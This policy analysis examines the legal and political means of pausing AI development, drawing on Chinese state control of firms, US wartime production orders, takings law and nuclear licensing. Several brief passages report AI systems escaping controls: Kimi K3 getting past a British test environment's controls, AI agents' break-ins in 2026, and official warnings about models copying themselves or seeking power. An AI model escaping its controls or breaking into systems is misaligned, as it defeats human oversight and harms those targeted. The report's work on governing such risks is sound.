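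The Chinese state also has influence inside companies. The law requires firms to support Communist Party cells among their staff. In some firms a state investor holds a "golden share", a tiny stake with unusual rights. One state fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary in 2021 and got one of its three board seats. Officials can also summon executives for a "regulatory talk". This informal pressure is much harder to resist than the American kind, because the company depends on the same government for licences and often for credit, and has little hope of winning in court.

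Officials have already used this influence to steer AI developers' choice of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips after officials encouraged it to, and that the failure of this attempt had delayed the model. A month later the newspaper reported that the cyberspace regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. These interventions may have slowed some training, but Beijing's aim was to depend less on American suppliers.

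### The halt to Ant Group's share sale

By 2020, Ant Group's payment app, Alipay, had about a billion users, and Ant had built a huge lending business on it. Banks put up nearly all the money for the loans and bore most of the risk, while Ant collected fees, so regulators had a real reason to worry. Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020, and expected to raise about $34 billion, more than any previous share sale had raised.

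On October 24 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech accusing regulators of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. On November 2 four agencies summoned Ma and two executives. Regulators also published draft rules that would make online lenders supply at least 30% of the money for joint loans. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing the meeting and the changing rules. Ant halted the Hong Kong listing itself, apologised to investors, returned their money and did not sue.

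Beijing stopped the sale within ten days of the speech, but changing the company took far longer, and Alipay kept running throughout. In April 2021 Ant agreed to become a financial holding company supervised by the central bank. Ma gave up control in January 2023. In July 2023, two years and eight months after the halt, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan (just under $1 billion) and said most of the problems had been fixed.

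The fine was a small part of the cost. Ant's share buyback that July valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its expected value at the listing. Its affiliate Alibaba paid a separate antitrust fine of 18.2 billion yuan and lost about four-fifths of its market value between October 2020 and October 2022. Ant's troubles explain only part of that fall, because Beijing was also cracking down on private tutoring and ride-hailing, lockdowns were hurting consumers, and interest rates were rising worldwide. Still, investors had seen that a company's prospects could change within days of a speech, and by 2023 officials were openly trying to win back the confidence of private business. In February 2025 Ma attended a meeting that President Xi Jinping held to encourage entrepreneurs.

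The Ant case is good evidence that Beijing can act fast and that a large private company will obey, but weaker evidence that Beijing could enforce a training pause. Everyone could see that Ant's shares were not trading, whereas verifying a training pause might require inspecting servers. Ant also gave up a share sale it could hope to attempt again later, but a developer that paused training could fall behind rivals at home and abroad.

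### Beijing's signals in November 2026

On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said that the government was speeding up legislation on AI. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that China will set safety standards covering models from development to operation and require developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Standards for the development stage could eventually give officials a legal basis for intervening in training, which the filing system does not provide.

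But Wang also promised companies transition periods and room to experiment. At the same press conference, Wang described plans to spread AI through mining, manufacturing, transport and medicine, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警*. A vice minister of justice had already called a comprehensive AI law a priority in May, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*.

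On November 16, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

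According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China's cyberspace regulator oversaw a safety framework in 2024 that raised the possibility of AI copying itself and seeking power, and a 2025 version made preventing loss of control a principle. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

The *Qiushi* essay called for better safety technology, firm red lines and international cooperation, starting with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. It did not propose slowing AI development. The journal's website had taken a similar position after the Hugging Face attack, when it published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") by 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026). That article asked leading companies to develop AI prudently but ruled out refusing to develop it.

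On October 16, China proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models and agents, and required exporters to register them immediately, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*. The proposal does not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Like the American order of June, it concerns who may receive the technology and would not stop a company from training models domestically.

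The Chinese government is not publicly known to have ordered any AI developer to slow or stop training. Officials often instruct companies privately, so such an order might exist, but some leading developers do not seem to be preparing for one. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

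### How much of its lead America would lose

The size of the US lead over China is uncertain. In September, President Trump put it at a year or a year and a half and cited it as a reason not to slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei estimates 6 to 12 months. Chinese models are already close enough to cause similar problems. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got past the controls of a British government test environment, The Straits Times reports.

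The gap in compute is wider. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch could identify, and China about 15%. Those figures are more than a year old, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop them from renting advanced American chips this way, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

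Suppose the American lead is nine months, meaning that Chinese developers at their normal pace would need nine months to reach today's American level. If American progress stopped completely, the lead would shrink by the length of the pause multiplied by China's pace:

| Length of American pause | Lead left if China keeps its normal pace | Lead left if China moves at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 7.5 months | 8.25 months |
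| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 3 months | 3 months |

Chinese developers might slow down during an American pause if they have been relying on distillation, because without new American models to copy they would have to make more discoveries themselves. The American lead would also shrink less if American researchers kept improving their methods while training stopped, as Anthropic's did in November. But Chinese companies could use the time to hire researchers and win customers from American rivals.

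Foreign rivalry is therefore a strong argument against a long, one-sided pause in training, but a weak one against a pause of a few weeks. It is also a weaker argument against a pause in release, because internal research would continue and foreign rivals could not train on the new models' answers. American developers would lose sales during a pause in release, and Chinese models could become the standard choice in other countries, but the American technical lead might grow.

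Trump's position on chips also fits poorly with his fear of losing the lead. In November he said he was willing to sell China older American chips, though he would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Every chip that China cannot buy makes a pause less risky for the United States. Trump responds that China will make its own chips if it can't buy American ones. That may be true in the long run, but it matters less for a pause of a few months.

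A more basic objection to the argument from rivalry is that it assumes whoever builds the most powerful AI first will be able to control it. If the *Qiushi* warning is right, a country could build such a system first and still lose control of it, and the other country would suffer too. This is a reason for both countries to slow down, but an American who expects China to carry on regardless may still prefer that the first such system be American.

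### Whether China would match a pause, and how anyone would know

Beijing could probably make its main AI companies stop large training runs. There are few of them, they depend on the state, and Ant gave way within a day. Smaller firms and local governments that want growth would be harder to control, and the government might exempt military research. Anyone who has already downloaded a Chinese model's weights could also keep modifying it.

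China's willingness to pause is a bigger obstacle. When Amodei and other American executives called for a slowdown in September, China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Their suspicion is understandable, because a pause that froze AI in both countries at its current level would leave the United States ahead, and Washington would probably keep its chip controls. China might want some of those controls lifted in return for a pause, and it would be hard to persuade Congress to agree.

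The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI safety. In September they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). After meeting Xi again in November, Trump said they would create "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super", but he gave no details, KJZZ reports. *Guardrails for the machine age*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, had urged them to go much further and agree on strict containment of models that improve themselves. Even if Trump wanted such an agreement, he might struggle to deliver it. An analyst told CNA that he has had less room to keep his promises to Xi since losing both houses of Congress.

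Each side would also need to know that the other had stopped. This would be easy to check for public releases but much harder for training. Satellites can find large data centres and may reveal how much heat they give off, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. Inspectors would need access to the chips, or to records of how companies use them, to find that out.

Neither the Chinese nor the American government seems ready to let foreign inspectors into its AI companies. CNA reports that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside its own companies, let alone foreign ones. American developers would fear that Chinese inspectors might steal their methods. Both governments might accept inspectors from a neutral body who could see only records of chip use, but they would first have to create that body. Beijing's power over its companies makes a Chinese pause possible,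 but it also makes cheating easier, because Beijing could publicly order its companies to stop and secretly help one of them continue. American officials could do the same with a classified project, although a free press and companies' duties to shareholders would make it harder to hide.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no means of checking compliance, but each country had good reasons to keep it whatever the other did. A training pause would be different, because a country that secretly carried on could gain months on its rival. The governments could start by telling each other about their largest training runs in advance. American intelligence agencies could compare those notices with satellite images of Chinese data centres, and China could do the same for American ones. An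 unexplained site would give the other government something specific to ask about, though it would not prove cheating.

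## Orders that stopped American industries in wartime

In wartime, American officials have stopped whole industries almost as fast as Beijing can, though they have far less everyday control over private companies. In 1942, the federal government ended the production of cars for civilians and closed gold mines across the country. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to keep them running, but the Supreme Court made him return them.

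### The end of civilian car production

By 1941 the government wanted carmakers to build tanks and aircraft engines, but they preferred to keep building cars. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) explains that car sales were recovering from the Depression, while military work meant buying tools and factories that would be of little use after the war. In 1940 the car industry used more steel and rubber than any other civilian industry, yet it had moved only 8% of its workers to defence production.

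The Office of Production Management, which President Roosevelt set up in January 1941, tried persuasion first. In April its head, William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, got carmakers to agree to build about a fifth fewer cars from August. They gave up little, because he measured the cut against a year of record production. A rival agency then announced a compulsory cut of 50% without consulting Knudsen's staff, and after much argument Knudsen imposed a cut of 43%.

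General Motors also offered something closer to a pause in development. Time reported in 1941 that the company planned no new models for the 1943 season and that other carmakers would probably follow. They could keep selling existing designs while their engineers worked for the military. Time put the gain at $35 million of machine tooling and 15 million hours of work.

The legal power to go further came from a 1940 defence law, which Congress amended in May 1941 to let the president allocate any material that defence needs had made scarce. Officials used this power to issue limitation orders, which capped or banned production of particular goods. The War Production Board's *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942) dates the first order on cars, L-2, to September 13, 1941, almost three months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt therefore had a legal basis for restricting car production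 before the attack, and had chosen to restrict it only mildly. Wanek credits the powers Congress gave him after the attack with settling who had authority over industry, but for companies at home, the law passed that December mainly let him reorganise agencies and speed up contracts.

After Pearl Harbor, officials took eight weeks to end civilian car production. They banned sales of new cars on January 1, 1942. Four days later they told the companies and unions that production would stop around January 31, according to the Office for Emergency Management's weekly bulletin, *Victory* (1942). They allowed factories to build 204,848 more cars in January to use up parts they had already made. On January 20 the new War Production Board issued order L-2-g, which banned production from February 1. A press cable in Papers Past's *War Industries* reported that the ban applied "regardless of existing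 contracts". Some assembly lines ran slightly past the deadline, and Ford built its last civilian car on February 10.

The ban lasted about three and a half years and covered cars and light trucks. The war effort needed heavy and medium trucks, so officials let companies build 15% more of them that February than a year earlier.

### Why the carmakers complied

The government replaced the carmakers' lost business with war orders. At the January meeting, officials offered the industry $5 billion in new orders, on top of the $4.5 billion it already held. The new orders came to about $1,345 for every car the industry had sold in 1940, when a basic Chevrolet cost around $700. By July 1942, Wanek reports, about 95% of the industry was doing defence work. Time later reported that Detroit employed 505,000 people making arms, slightly more than it had ever employed making cars before the war.

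The ban, rather than money, explains the timing, because the government had been offering the carmakers war contracts since 1940. The ban took away the more profitable option of making civilian cars. It also solved the prisoner's dilemma that AI developers now face, since Ford could stop making cars without losing customers to General Motors. A company that wanted to cheat would have needed steel and rubber, which the War Production Board controlled.

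Pearl Harbor also made resistance politically very difficult. Union leaders and executives promised to help with the conversion. The New York Times, quoted by Defense Media Network, found Detroit resigned to the ban, though with some "resentment". Other Americans were making sacrifices too, and that February the Office for Emergency Management was preparing readers for sugar rationing and less wool in their clothes.

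Converting factories to war work was still expensive. According to *Conversion*, a 1942 booklet from the Office for Emergency Management, a quarter of the car industry's facilities consisted of machinery too specialised for any war work, and another half needed extensive retooling. The booklet predicted that millions of workers across American industry would temporarily lose their jobs during the changeover.

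Companies that stop also worry about getting their customers back. Under a British scheme, some firms in an industry switched to war work while others made all the civilian goods. *Conversion* gives the example of three makers of metal eyelets for shoes, two of which switched to rivets while the third supplied the eyelets. The government took steps to ensure that the firms that switched would recover their workers, tools and customers after the war. An AI developer that paused while a competitor carried on would want a similar guarantee, but it is hard to see how a government could return customers who had rebuilt their products around a rival's model.

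### The order that closed the gold mines

Gold mine owners had no substitute work to turn to. In 1942 the United States was short of copper, mining machinery and skilled miners. Officials had already given gold mines the lowest priority for equipment, so by March the owners were working with whatever they had in stock. But the gold mines still employed miners whom the copper mines needed.

On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208. It relied on the same law as the car orders, which Congress had strengthened in March with criminal penalties. The order worked in stages:

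1. Owners had to begin closing down at once.
2. After seven days they could not break new ore or do development work.
3. After 60 days they had to stop everything except the maintenance that kept the mine safe and usable.

Small mines could continue. An underground mine counted as small if it had produced no more than 1,200 tons of ore in 1941 and now kept below 100 tons a month. Owners could appeal if the order caused them exceptional hardship. They had to keep records of their equipment and output for at least two years and let government inspectors see them. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed the order could go to prison or lose access to controlled materials.

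The order stayed in force until the Board revoked it on June 30, 1945, almost 33 months after issuing it. It did little to help copper production, because the Board could close gold mines but had no power to send the miners elsewhere. The Supreme Court later called the number who moved to copper and similar mines "disappointingly small". A government that halted AI training in the hope of moving researchers into safety work might have the same problem, since the researchers could join a start-up or a foreign laboratory instead.

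### Why the mine owners got nothing

The first owner sued in 1950, five years after the order ended. Several owners eventually persuaded the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the government, that L-208 had taken their right to mine gold. The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Court of Claims' decision by seven votes to two in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958).

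Justice Harold Burton, writing for the majority, treated L-208 as a regulation because the government had not occupied the mines, used them or made the owners sell their equipment. Seven years earlier, the Court had required compensation in a case where the government had taken possession of a coal mine to prevent a strike. Burton said that whether a regulation amounts to a taking depends on the circumstances. Here the restriction was temporary, officials had considered it carefully, and the country was at war. He thought economic losses from wartime restrictions were minor compared with the lives and freedom that people lose in war without compensation.

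The order's preamble mentioned only scarce materials, but officials mostly wanted the miners, and the law did not let them move workers by force. This gave the owners a good argument, but Burton answered that conserving equipment was also a real aim, and that officials could lawfully consider how an order about materials would affect the supply of labour. He added that the normal remedy for an arbitrary order is to ask a court to block it, not to wait and seek compensation.

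Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, pointing out that L-208 was the only order of the war that explicitly required a lawful, productive industry to shut down at severe cost. Unlike a car factory, which could switch to making tanks, a gold mine could only mine gold. The government wanted the mines idle and the miners released, and it got both, so Harlan saw no practical difference between the order and a seizure. He thought it absurd that compensation should depend on whether officials had planted an American flag at the mine.

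Harlan better describes what happened to the owners, but his approach would be hard to limit. Wartime regulation hurt many businesses, and courts would have had to decide which had lost enough to be paid. Central Eureka remains the nearest precedent for ordering a company to stop without compensating it.

### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952 the steelworkers' union was about to strike over pay, and President Truman believed that a steel shortage would endanger American troops in Korea. On April 8 he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and run them, to keep production going rather than stop it. The companies' own managers stayed in charge day to day, but now acted for the government.

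Truman could instead have sought a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to delay the strike for up to 80 days, but he thought this pointless because the union had already postponed the strike for longer than that at his request. A 1948 law on military conscription let the government seize a plant that failed to fill a compulsory defence order, and the Defense Production Act at that time let it requisition property, but the government considered these procedures too slow. Congress had discussed giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes when it wrote Taft-Hartley, and had decided against it.

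The government's lawyer told the trial judge, David Pine, that President Truman's seizure of the steel mills rested on the president's inherent powers and not on any statute. Pine rejected this argument on April 29, 1952, and on June 2 the Supreme Court agreed with him, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that only Congress could authorise such a seizure. Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented because he thought the military emergency justified Truman's action. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which set out three categories of presidential power, became the most influential.

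Truman returned the mills the same day, 55 days after he had seized them. The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

### How well these cases fit AI

The orders on cars and gold had a basis in statute and lasted until officials withdrew them. Truman's seizure had no such basis, and the courts ended it within eight weeks. The comparison is imperfect because no court ruled on L-208 until after the war, and the steel companies had an unusually strong reason to sue, since they expected the government to raise their workers' wages. Still, a president who relied on inherent authority alone to order an AI developer to stop training would probably lose in court about as quickly as Truman did. Pine ruled three weeks after the seizure, and Judge Lin ruled about as quickly in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

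A president who relied on the Defense Production Act would have a better chance. Congress based the Act's allocation power on the wartime laws, and Central Eureka suggests that an order about scarce materials can also serve another purpose. The case would help officials who reserved a developer's chips partly for defence work and partly because they feared what the developer was training. It would help them much less if they had no use for the chips, because Burton relied on real wartime shortages of copper and machinery.

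He also relied heavily on the war. The Defense Production Act does not require a declared war, but judges are likely to be less patient with a peacetime order to stop training, particularly after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs. Truman lost in court even while American soldiers were fighting and dying in Korea.

A bigger difference is that the government in 1942 stopped production it didn't need to get more of what it did need. Germany gained nothing when American carmakers stopped making family cars. The Pentagon, by contrast, wants the most capable AI models for its own use and worries that China will build them first. A war would therefore give a president more legal power over AI developers but also a stronger reason to tell them to hurry. The wartime precedents fit best if officials believe that a model threatens the country's own defences, or that a developer is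 using chips or electricity the military needs more.

Wartime inspectors also had an easier job than AI inspectors would, because they could count cars, weigh ore and see whether a mine was working. The small-mine exemption could stay fixed at 1,200 tons because no new method was likely to extract eight times as much gold from a ton of ore. A similar exemption for small training runs would need frequent revision as training methods improved. The maintenance rule in L-208 is a more useful model. A training ban could likewise let developers fix security faults and test for dangers, if officials defined those activities narrowly enough.

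In some ways, AI development would be easier to stop than a car factory. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can interrupt a run and resume it later without retooling. If the government stopped only new training, as General Motors stopped designing new models in 1941, developers could keep selling their existing models and would need fewer government contracts to replace lost business. If it also stopped sales, replacing that business with contracts, as the government did in wartime, would be very expensive. Anthropic's revenue in a single recent quarter was nearly twice the $9.5 billion in war orders for the whole car industry. Those orders would be worth far more in today's dollars, but the government was then turning much of the national economy over to the war and had an enormous number of things to buy. It doesn't have comparable needs for AI developers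 to fill. Safety testing and defensive cybersecurity could use some of their chips, but probably not most of them.

Pausing AI development has nothing like the public consent that wartime orders had after Pearl Harbor. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 led to investigations and calls for pacing, but the companies kept their customers and the president kept encouraging them to build. In 1941, before the attack, the danger also seemed distant to many Americans, and officials only partly cut car production even though they had much of the legal power they later used. An AI law passed before a disaster might likewise go underused until one happened, but it would then let a government act within weeks.

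### What the government might owe for an idle data centre or model

Takings law has changed since 1958, mostly in owners' favour, and the owner of a gold mine closed today could cite two later Supreme Court rulings. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Court held that if a regulation amounts to a taking, the government must pay for the period it was in force, even if it later withdraws the rule. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), it held that a regulation that destroys all the economic value of a piece of land normally requires payment, without courts having to weigh other factors.

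These cases give an AI developer only limited help. In the Lake Tahoe case, the Court reasoned that a temporary ban is not a total loss because the land regains its value when the ban ends. The rule in *Lucas* also concerns land. The Court said in *Lucas* that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. Since chips and model weights are not land, a court would probably weigh the circumstances instead of applying the *Lucas* rule, as the Court did in the Lake Tahoe case.

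For a data centre, the answer would depend on what the owner could still do with it. If the government banned only training, the owner could use the chips to answer customers' requests, and the claim would be weak. A ban on all use would be much more like L-208, but the loss would be heavier because chips go out of date. The gold was still in the ground in 1945, although some mines never reopened. If a chip earns money for five years, an order as long as L-208 would use up more than half its working life. A judge who agreed with Burton about gold could still reasonably decide that this loss was too large for one company to bear.

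The government would be in a worse position if it used the chips itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes goods, in that case part of farmers' raisin crop, just as it must for land. Freezing property for later purchase can also be a taking. In an opinion reproduced in vLex's *Central Eureka Mining Company v. United States*, the Court of Claims recalled a wartime order that made owners keep their silk until the government requisitioned it. The court had treated that order as a taking. Officials who told a cloud company to keep 100,000 chips idle until the Pentagon needed them would be doing something similar.

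An unreleased model is probably property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, and a developer guards its weights at least as closely as a chemical company guards its formulas. A ban on release would let the developer keep its secret and perhaps use the model internally, but the developer would lose sales, and a model held for a year might be nearly worthless by the time customers could buy it. However, courts have long allowed governments to ban dangerous products without compensating the owners. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court upheld a state ban on making alcohol that left a brewery nearly worthless. A government with good evidence that a model could help attackers would have a stronger case for paying nothing than the War Production Board had, because gold mining was harmless.

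The developer's expectations would also matter. Monsanto could not claim payment for secrets it had handed over when the law already allowed the government to use them. Similarly, a company that trained a model after Congress passed a licensing law could hardly claim surprise if it failed to get a licence. A company whose finished model suddenly became illegal would have a better claim to compensation, especially if it had to delete the weights.

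The government could still face a takings claim if it asked a company to stop instead of ordering it to. During the 2009 rescue of the car industry, the government made aid to General Motors and Chrysler depend on plans that led them to drop many dealers. The dealers sued, and in *A & D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014) a federal appeals court said that such pressure could be a taking if it amounted to coercion. Some dealers later lost because they could not prove that their franchises would have been worth anything without the rescue. An AI developer with paying customers would find it easier to prove that its business had value, but it would also have to show that it had not stopped voluntarily.

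Any compensation would also arrive late. The gold-mine owners waited almost 16 years from the order to the final ruling. A developer with monthly chip bills could go bankrupt long before a court decided whether the government had to pay. A payment schedule in the law authorising the pause would therefore be worth much more to the developer than the right to sue.

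## Nuclear energy: state monopoly, licensing and shutdown orders

In 1946 Congress made nuclear energy a government monopoly. In 1954 it let private companies in, but only with a licence. A company that builds a reactor can't switch it on until officials agree, whereas a carmaker in 1941 could keep making cars until the government ordered it to stop.

### DuPont's one-dollar contract

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, relied on private companies for much of its engineering. In autumn 1942 its head, General Leslie Groves, asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and run its plutonium plants. DuPont hesitated. Its experts thought regular production by 1945 was possible but unlikely, and the work would take technical staff the company was already short of, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. Groves said the outcome of the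 war might depend on DuPont's answer. Crawford Greenewalt, later DuPont's president, recalled in an account published by the Nuclear Museum that it then "became a question of patriotic duty".

The government agreed to pay all of DuPont's costs and to cover any losses or liabilities. DuPont gave up any patents and took a fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War, and its leaders did not want to face that again. Groves wrote in his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, that auditors later asked for 33 cents back because the government had paid the whole dollar before the contract's term ended.

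DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, and it left in 1946 despite a plea from the Secretary of War. The plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, kept running because the government owned them and General Electric took over. TIME's *How to Make a Buck* reported that in 1950 DuPont agreed to build new plants for the hydrogen bomb programme for another one-dollar fee.

An AI developer working on DuPont's terms would lose little from a pause, because the government would pay its bills and it would have no customers to lose. But the developer couldn't force a pause by refusing to work, because the government could hire another company to run the same data centre.

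### The monopoly of 1946

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and made it the owner of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Only the AEC could own the plants that produced them, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run the AEC's plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections. Researchers could borrow material, but the AEC had to recall it from anyone who ignored safety standards or used it for an undisclosed purpose.

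The law also controlled knowledge. Information about making atomic weapons or producing the material for them was secret from the moment someone thought of it, unless the AEC released it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The law banned patents on inventions useful only for producing such material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation.

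This law barred private companies from building their own power reactors, which amounted to an eight-year halt to commercial development. Congress promised to pay anyone whose material the government took, but the halt cost taxpayers little because the government had financed nearly everything itself and no company had nuclear customers to lose.

By 1954 the case for a government monopoly was weaker. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, so extreme secrecy no longer protected an American lead, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts*. Republicans, who then controlled Congress, also preferred private ownership. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors, but the government still owned the uranium that fueled them until Congress changed that rule in 1964.

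### How licensing stops a plant

Under the 1954 Act, a company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a separate licence to operate it. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for both together. Either way, the company has to show that the plant will be safe, and it can't operate the plant until officials approve. American AI developers, by contrast, can train and release models unless officials act to stop them.

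When a company needs separate approvals, getting only the first can be very expensive. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but the county government decided in 1983 that people could not safely evacuate the area and refused to take part in emergency planning. By the time the plant got its full-power licence in 1989, its owner had agreed to sell it to New York State for one dollar and never run it commercially. In return, the state let the company recover most of the cost through higher electricity bills, a rare case of a government arranging compensation for a company that gave up a finished product.

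The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. It began basing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s, and most sites now have at least two. They live nearby and can walk into the control room unannounced.

The NRC can also shut a running plant. Federal agencies must normally warn a licence holder and give it a chance to correct a problem before suspending its licence, but the Administrative Procedure Act makes exceptions for wilful violations and for threats to public health or safety. In those cases the NRC can make its order effective immediately. The company can ask for a hearing, but the plant usually stays shut while it waits.

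The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order reactors to shut down before an accident happens. On March 13, 1979, it gave the owners of five reactors 48 hours to shut them down because engineers had found an error in a computer program used to check whether the reactors' pipes would survive an earthquake. An AI regulator with the same power could stop a company from using a model if its safety tests were found to be faulty, without first proving that the model was dangerous.

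### The pause after Three Mile Island

Two weeks later, on March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and about half of its core melted. The NRC stopped issuing new licences while it investigated. In February 1980 it began letting finished plants load fuel and run tests at low power. It issued the next full-power licence that August, about 17 months after the accident.

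The NRC could impose this pause without a new law or evidence against any particular plant, because it only had to withhold approval. It used the time to rethink its rules, and says it afterwards took several subjects more seriously, including operator training, emergency planning and the way small equipment failures can cause severe accidents.

Most of the roughly 70 reactors that already had licences kept running during the pause, and companies with construction permits could go on building. The nearest AI equivalent would be a freeze on new releases that left existing models on sale and let training continue.

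The other, undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut much longer. It was down for refuelling on the day of the accident, and the NRC did not let it restart until October 1985.

The NRC licensed more than 40 other reactors over the following decade, most of them begun well before the accident. It did not authorise construction of a new reactor again until 2012. Orders for reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as electricity demand slowed and building costs rose, so this gap is weak evidence for opponents of an AI pause who could cite it to show that a temporary stop can become permanent. AI developers have no such shortage of demand, and most would probably resume as soon as they could.

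### Two years without Peach Bottom

The NRC moved faster against the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania. On March 24, 1987, its regional office heard that operators were sleeping in the control room. According to an internal NRC memo, an investigator interviewed staff throughout the weekend and established that there was an immediate safety concern. On March 31, a week after the tip, the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, to shut one reactor within 36 hours and keep the other, already off for refuelling, out of service (*Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987).

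Investigators found that staff had been sleeping or not paying attention for at least five months, mostly on the night shift, and that managers knew or should have known. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. A lack of reasonable assurance is easier to show than the imminent catastrophe that the emergency AI bills in Congress require.

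The plant stayed shut for two years. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3–0 to let it restart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, its largest fine at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric far more than the fine. The company had to replace the missing electricity, and state regulators put the extra cost for April 1987 alone at $5.85 million, or about the amount of the fine every six days. The company promised not to charge customers for replacement power needed solely because of the order, and the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) required it to justify any other outage costs it wanted to pass on. An AI law could similarly bar a developer from billing customers for a model it had to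 take offline through its own fault.

The Peach Bottom order worked about as well as a stop order can. It was quick and legally solid, and the company obeyed. But even with inspectors based at the plant, operators had been sleeping on duty for months before the NRC acted. Earlier penalties had not worked either. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a summary of a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the company had paid $485,000 over eight notices of violation between 1970 and 1987. The auditors also found that the NRC had no set criteria for what should happen after a shutdown. They thought it still handled the restart reasonably, but an AI developer would have a strong argument that a two-year pause without agreed criteria was arbitrary.

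### Why reactor builders wanted a cap on liability

Companies could own reactors from 1954 but were reluctant to build them, because one bad accident could ruin even a large manufacturer. In March 1957 a government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. A Westinghouse executive told Congress that his company could not risk its financial stability on such a project.

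Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Owners of large reactors had to buy the $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The Act capped liability for one accident at the total of $560 million, 8% of the study's worst case. Victims of a larger accident would have to ask Congress for the rest. People living near planned reactors challenged the cap. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), accepting that the plants probably would not be finished without the cap.

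Critics call the cap a subsidy for risk, because a company that will never pay the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. They are right in principle, but nobody knows how large the subsidy is. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 per reactor a year, while a 1990 academic study had put it above $20 million. Its size depends on the chance of an accident large enough to exceed the cap, which has never happened in the United States. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, far below the cap.

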